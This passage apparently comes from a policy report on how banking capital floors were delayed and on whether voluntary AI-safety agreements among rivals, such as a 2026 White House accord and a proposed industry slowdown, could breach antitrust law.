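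Regulators have delayed even this rule. The committee first planned to phase it in between 2022 and 2027, then moved everything back a year because of the pandemic. The EU started in 2025 at 50% and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030, with easier treatment of some mortgages and company loans until at least the end of 2032. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its version to 2027, partly to wait until American plans were clearer. The next month, Canada's regulator froze its floor at 67.5% until further notice.

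American regulators proposed their version of the floor in 2023 and had not adopted it by the end of 2025, although an older law already stops large American banks from using their models to go below the general minimum. Each country has been reluctant to bind its own banks before the others bind theirs. Even so, the floor is in force in much of the world, unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties.

### Agreements between rivals and antitrust law

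AI companies could also agree to restrain themselves without waiting for a law. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

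The audits might make breaches more visible, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks little more than bad publicity. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. The accord also leaves out Chinese developers, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had rejected cooperating with them.

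An agreement that slowed AI companies down could be illegal. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow AI development together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. They claim that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a paid subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

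Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver to begin the work.

The subscribers may find it hard to prove an agreement, because American courts usually require more evidence than similar public statements. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the case was still at an early stage on 3 October, and no court had approved it as a class action.

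If firms agree to keep a safeguard and the agreement is found to break antitrust law, good intentions may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court would not accept that competition itself was dangerous and left any exception to Congress. To a customer, an agreement between two firms to keep a costly safeguard can look much like an agreement to sell a worse product.

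The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The suit therefore threatens private agreements much more than laws. Rivals can usually share a technical standard such as the Model Context Protocol without legal trouble, because it makes their products more useful to customers. A joint limit on how many hidden steps a model may take per token would be easier to challenge in court, because it would deliberately hold performance back.
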